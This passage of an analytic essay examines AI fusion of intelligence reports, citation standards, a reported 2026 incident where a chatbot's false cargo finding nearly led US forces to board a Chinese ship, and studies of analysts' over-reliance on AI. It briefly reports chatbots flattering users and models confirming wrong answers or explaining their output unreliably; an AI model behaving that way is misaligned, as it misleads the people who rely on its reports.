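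*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, an article about the standard by the company Babel Street, reproduces the standard's sample citation for a language model. The citation names the platform and gives the full prompt, which requests a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. Readers can see what the model was asked to do, which is useful, but not whether it did it well or whether the articles it cited exist. Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser on open sources, told GovCIO Media & Research that the standard lets agencies cite an AI system's judgments and how the system reached them, and added, "You just can't outsource this out to a machine."

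The standard addresses part of the critics' case. It makes AI use visible in citations, and its rule on resold data could help a reader notice that two commercial products rely on the same original. But it covers open and commercial material, not the fusion of secret reports. It also doesn't settle who should be cleared to check a system that draws on several compartments. A broader directive from January 2025, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, covers how the agencies govern and manage the AI they develop, buy or use. Unpublished rules may cover how AI is cited in secret work, as an unpublished standard covered the citation of open sources before 2024.

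Extending the standard to secret reports would be complicated, because an analyst's prompt might mention the official or his brother-in-law, and agencies would have to hide that part of the citation from many readers. Under the current public rules, an analyst who asks a chatbot to summarise the hostile country's freight timetable should cite the tool and the prompt. This standard does not require anyone to cite the tool or the prompt when another system combines the official's report, the quartermaster's call and the satellite photographs into the judgment that reaches the president.

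## What is lost when no analyst can answer for the sources

Secrecy rules rarely cut a president off from the sources completely, because the president can ask the analyst how good the evidence is, and the analyst can ask the officer who meets the ministry official. The sceptic's critics think AI fusion could remove the analyst from this chain. Their argument runs:

1. Leaders could test an assessment by questioning people who knew its sources, directly or through a briefer.
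2. Secrecy rules left those people in place, because somebody had to read the reports in order to combine them.
3. AI fusion can produce an assessment when nobody has read the reports behind it.

Therefore AI fusion can take away a check that secrecy rules had left standing.

Nobody planned the arrangement that the second premise describes. ICD 206, the American directive on sourcing, requires agencies to record what an assessment rests on, but not to have a person who has read it all. There usually was such a person, because an agency had no other way to turn a telephone call, some photographs and a dinner conversation into a paragraph. An agency that adopts AI fusion can therefore lose this person without breaking a rule, or even deciding to.

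The first premise needs some care, because the questioning that removed weak claims from Colin Powell's speech on Iraq left in claims from the source known as Curveball. But the critics only need to claim that questioning sometimes worked and that leaders had nothing better.

### How the person who knows can disappear

In the simplest case, no analyst writes the product. Suppose a system produces the page about the launchers overnight from 300 inputs, and the president asks how anyone knows this. The people who know the individual sources are still at work. The officer who meets the ministry official can describe the dinner, and a linguist at the NSA can play the quartermaster's call. But nobody can tell the briefer which of them to contact, or that the official matters more than all the other inputs together.

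An agency could assign an analyst to find out. At five minutes a report, reading 300 reports would take 25 hours, which is fast enough for a decision due next month but not for one due tonight. Software could shorten this by picking out the few reports that change the conclusion. The president's loss would then depend on whether the agency had built that software and had an analyst free to use it. The CIA's first AI-generated report may have been a product of this kind.

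The loss is harder to notice when an analyst signs what a machine wrote. The briefer knows whom to call, but the analyst may have read only the draft, not the reports behind it. If the president asks how the official heard about the launchers, an analyst who hasn't read those reports can only repeat what the draft says.

A system's draft that an analyst has signed may still be more accurate than an item written by hand. Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts writing by hand make a serious mistake about the evidence in 60 of every 1,000 items, and that the system makes such a mistake in 50 of every 1,000. An analyst who skims the system's drafts catches 10 of those 50 mistakes, while one who opens the cited reports catches 40. Suppose also that when the president asks about a mistaken item, an analyst who has read the reports discovers the mistake half the time, and one who has only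 skimmed the draft never does.

| Who prepares the items | Mistakes that reach the president, per 1,000 items | Mistakes left if the president asks about every one |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst, by hand | 60 | 30 |
| A system, with an analyst who skims | 40 | 40 |
| A system, with an analyst who reads the reports | 10 | 5 |

On these figures, a president is better off with the skimmed drafts unless he or she asks about at least two-thirds or so of the mistaken items. Hardly any president would ask that much on an ordinary morning, which favours the sceptic. Before a war or a raid, though, a leader's staff may go through the evidence line by line, as Powell's did. The last row is the best for everyone, but somebody has to read the reports, and saving that time was part of the reason for using AI. Hughes and colleagues warned in their British study that checking AI output by hand could cancel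 the gain in speed.

Agencies lose people most slowly when experienced analysts leave and nobody replaces them. An analyst with ten years' experience knows that the brother-in-law's section never sees movement orders. No report about the launchers mentions this, so a newcomer could read them all and still not know it. Junior analysts learn such things partly by writing drafts and arguing over them with someone senior. If software writes the drafts, they get less of this practice, even in an agency that keeps all its senior staff. Although an agency can immediately order its analysts to open the reports they cite, it would need years to rebuild lost experience.

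### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report containing an AI-generated finding circulated in the American military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship, and American forces nearly boarded it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

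The report came from an analyst at US Special Operations Command, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's account. The analyst had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The system combined open-source material with intercepted communications from classified government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, and sent it out.

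Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them and a third source said aircraft were already in the air. According to CNN's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials "dug deeper" into the report just before the operation, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the material. They stopped the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

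CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that commercial and government systems are not necessarily very different. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific headquarters answered CNN's questions, and the public accounts don't explain why the officials looked again. The safeguard is fairly solid if officials always examine the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, but the United States was lucky if one of them just happened to find the claim odd.

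It also matters who found the mistake, and the accounts differ. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst. If that is right, the analyst could answer for the report's sources, though only belatedly. But CNN's own wording credits officials who examined the analyst's report.

### What the format hid

Critics of AI fusion can point to the second use of AI, which only made the finding look official. According to Ynet, military decision-makers are used to treating the standard report as reliable. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

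Trusting the format was understandable, because when only trained people wrote such reports, the layout was modest evidence that one of them had weighed the material. A chatbot can now produce the same layout in seconds for any finding, so the layout is no longer much evidence of the work behind it. The officers who received the report could have exposed the problem by asking how anyone knew what the cargo was, but nothing on the page would have prompted them to ask. The truthful answer, that a chatbot had worked it out from a manifest and some other material, would not have revealed any source or method of interception.

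A sceptic can reply that AI replaced nobody, since a human analyst had the manifest intelligence, chose the question, used the chatbot and circulated the result. The officials who stopped the operation did so by checking what the report was based on, and AI did not prevent them from doing that. Analysts can also misjudge a cargo without a chatbot, as they did with the tanker trucks at Iraqi depots in 2002.

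The sceptic is right that having an analyst involved was no protection. The analyst either didn't know how the chatbot had inferred a weapons programme from a manifest or didn't check, and so could not have answered for the finding when it went out. This counts against any agency that thinks a human name on a report is enough. But the way the episode ended is good evidence for the critics, because somebody could still get at the underlying intelligence, understood it, and had just enough time. If the system had drawn on several hundred reports from compartments that none of those officials could enter, they might have had nothing to examine except the report itself.

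The officials also had only one report to deal with. CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under different safety procedures, and Schuler notes that they have no single standard for verifying what AI generates. The Jerusalem Post quotes a January 2026 memo in which the Pentagon promises to put leading AI models in the hands of "our three million civilian and military personnel", at every level of classification. If even a very small share of those personnel send out unchecked findings in official formats, officials will have far more reports to question than they can manage in the hour before an operation.

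### Whether people check what AI gives them

We can't tell from one near miss how often analysts pass on a chatbot's finding unchecked, but research on chatbot users gives some reason to worry. Defense One (2026) describes a January study from the Wharton business school, which found that people using language models spent less and less time examining the results or using their own judgment. They relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, a habit the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A February paper from Princeton found that chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users gave them false confidence and kept them within their existing biases.

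These failures need different remedies. An analyst who has surrendered her judgment never opens the manifest, so an agency could help by requiring her to. But if a chatbot has encouraged an analyst's hunch, she may open the manifest and see what she expected to see, so she needs a colleague who doesn't share the hunch.

Both studies concern chatbot users in general. Intelligence analysts might do better because they are trained to doubt what they read, or worse because many of them work under tight deadlines. Defense One also quotes a warning that experienced analysts in particular may lose the incentive to use the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. The analyst who knows about the brother-in-law's section might sense that something is wrong with the launcher story before she can say why, but drop her doubt because the draft reads well.

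Senior officials were much warier in an exercise that Hughes and colleagues ran at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the government. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also gave 16 senior officials a fictional election-security scenario with made-up results from an AI system that sorts items into categories.

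The 16 officials questioned the AI findings far more closely than they usually question intelligence. A few asked how developers had trained the system and how well it had performed. All were uncomfortable with results from models that nobody could interpret, and wanted confirmation from evidence people could check. They trusted AI more to notice that something had happened than to explain why. They thought an AI finding could justify further investigation but not, on its own, high-stakes action.

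By that standard, no aircraft would have taken off to intercept the Chinese ship. But the British officials knew that the findings came from AI, because that was the point of the exercise. They also knew that researchers were watching, and Hughes and colleagues accept that this may have changed the officials' behaviour. The American officials seem to have learned about the chatbot only when they investigated, and readers can't be wary of AI in a report that looks as though a person wrote it.

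A label would help, though it has drawbacks. One British participant feared that details about a tool might lead decision-makers to give that tool more weight and discard other sources. A late warning also may not undo a first impression. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an AI-assisted report that predicts an imminent attack and keeps shaping leaders' view of the threat after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower.

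The exercise also reflects an earlier period. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became part of daily life, and by April 2026 the CIA was planning to put AI into all its analytic platforms. The technology has changed too. Developers can test a system that sorts items into categories on thousands of examples with known answers and report how often it is wrong. A reader has no comparable error rate to ask about when a language model writes a paragraph about one ship's cargo.

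Most participants in the British study thought that a finished assessment would usually need to say only that AI had been used, and that the analyst would deal with the rest. In the method Hughes and colleagues propose, the analyst examines technical measures such as the model's error rates and the origin of its training data. She reduces them to two ratings, one for accuracy and one for past consistency, then combines those into a single statement of statistical confidence, which helps her choose a word such as "probably" for the minister. One participant said that a report requiring "any skill and interpretation" from its reader had gone wrong.

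This is sensible for a minister with ten minutes, but it depends on the analyst being able to explain what "probably" summarises when the minister asks. The analyst must also be more expert in the subject than the model to notice when its output is irrelevant, and Hughes and colleagues caution that she may not be.

They also recommend short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings that depend on AI findings, with help from the government's scientific advisers. Before the boarding, such an adviser might have explained how often a chatbot misreads a manifest, but would not have known where this manifest came from or whether it was genuine. A briefing that covers only the AI system could reassure a leader even though no one has vouched for the sources.

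### Who is leaving, and why

The agencies don't publish how many analysts they employ, so outsiders can't tell whether AI has begun to replace analysts. Most of the publicly known departures have other causes. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes a campaign of firings and clearance revocations that is teaching intelligence officers to keep silent. Others lost their posts in the June 2026 shake-up at ODNI or through budget cuts at the National Intelligence Council.

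None of this is evidence that AI drives analysts out. Even in an agency that doesn't use AI, an analyst who loses her clearance can no longer open the official's report, and a frightened one may not admit how weak the evidence is. A sceptic could fairly say that in 2025 and 2026, politics did more than AI to reduce the number of people able to give a president a frank answer.

But AI could make such losses easier to overlook. At the National Intelligence Council, slower output and the lack of an Iran assessment at least signaled to officials that something was wrong. If software had been writing the drafts, the same cuts might have left the number of assessments unchanged. The White House would then have discovered the gap only when it asked a question nobody could answer.

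AI may eventually lead to staff cuts too. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 American estimate that AI tools for work such as transcription and research could save an analyst more than 45 days a year, about a fifth of a 225-day working year. An office of ten analysts could spend the 450 days it gains reading the reports its systems cite, or it could cut two posts and produce the same number of pages. The people who set its budget would probably find the second option easier to measure.

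### What the sceptic can say in reply

Agencies insist that people remain responsible. The Pentagon's AI principles, as Schuler summarises them, require military systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and require personnel to use them with appropriate judgment. The Special Operations analyst was presumably responsible in this sense and sent out a false report anyway. Traceability is more useful than this kind of responsibility. If the ship report had listed the chatbot's sources and marked its inferences, a junior officer could have checked the claim before anyone prepared to board.

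Another reply is that human knowledge often fails to reach the people who need it. In late February 2026 an American missile struck a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. An intelligence analyst had noted that the site was a school, but the military missed the note, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Investigators also found that the military's systems did not share information with one another. AI's role is disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, and explains that AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets, whereas planners would have selected this site in advance.

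In this case somebody knew the crucial fact, but it made no difference. Better software might have shown the planners the note, and The Decoder observes that AI is supposed to close such gaps. The critics' argument is about what leaders can find out by asking, so an analyst nobody consults doesn't support it. The critics therefore have to defend the habit of consulting analysts as well as the analysts' jobs.

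If an agency follows the critics' remedy and lets its systems use only as many reports as its analysts can read, it will leave most of what it collects unused. British participants thought AI could find patterns too complex for people to see, and one warned that refusing to use it might end in "intelligence failure". A president might reasonably accept an assessment that nobody can fully answer for if the alternative is no warning at all, but that limitation should at least be stated in the assessment.

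The sceptic can also suggest that the leader question the system itself. It would be available at any hour and could answer as many follow-up questions as the leader had. It could list the reports it had used and show which searches had found nothing. An analyst would struggle to do either in five minutes. The system might also send a question to the officer who meets the official and have her reply by morning.

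A president who relied on this would have to be careful about which answers to believe. A list of reports recorded by ordinary software is fairly trustworthy. A model's own explanation of why it wrote "probably" is much less so, as practitioners who want analysts to keep making the judgments have argued. Asking the system whether it is sure may be worthless. If the chatbot that misidentified the ship's cargo confirms its wrong answers as readily as its right ones, its confirmation would be no more useful to a commander than the agreement of an agency that merely follows another. The commander would need a check whose result depends on whether the answer is right, such as having a person open the manifest.

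A second AI system, built separately and starting fresh from the manifest, might also do this, and might one day do it better than a tired analyst. But a sceptic who relies on that possibility is now claiming that AI can take over answering questions as well as writing assessments, which is different from the original claim that leaders lose little because they never saw the sources. Researchers could test the new claim by giving officials assessments with known flaws, letting some question the system and others question the analysts who had read the reports, and counting how many flaws each group found.
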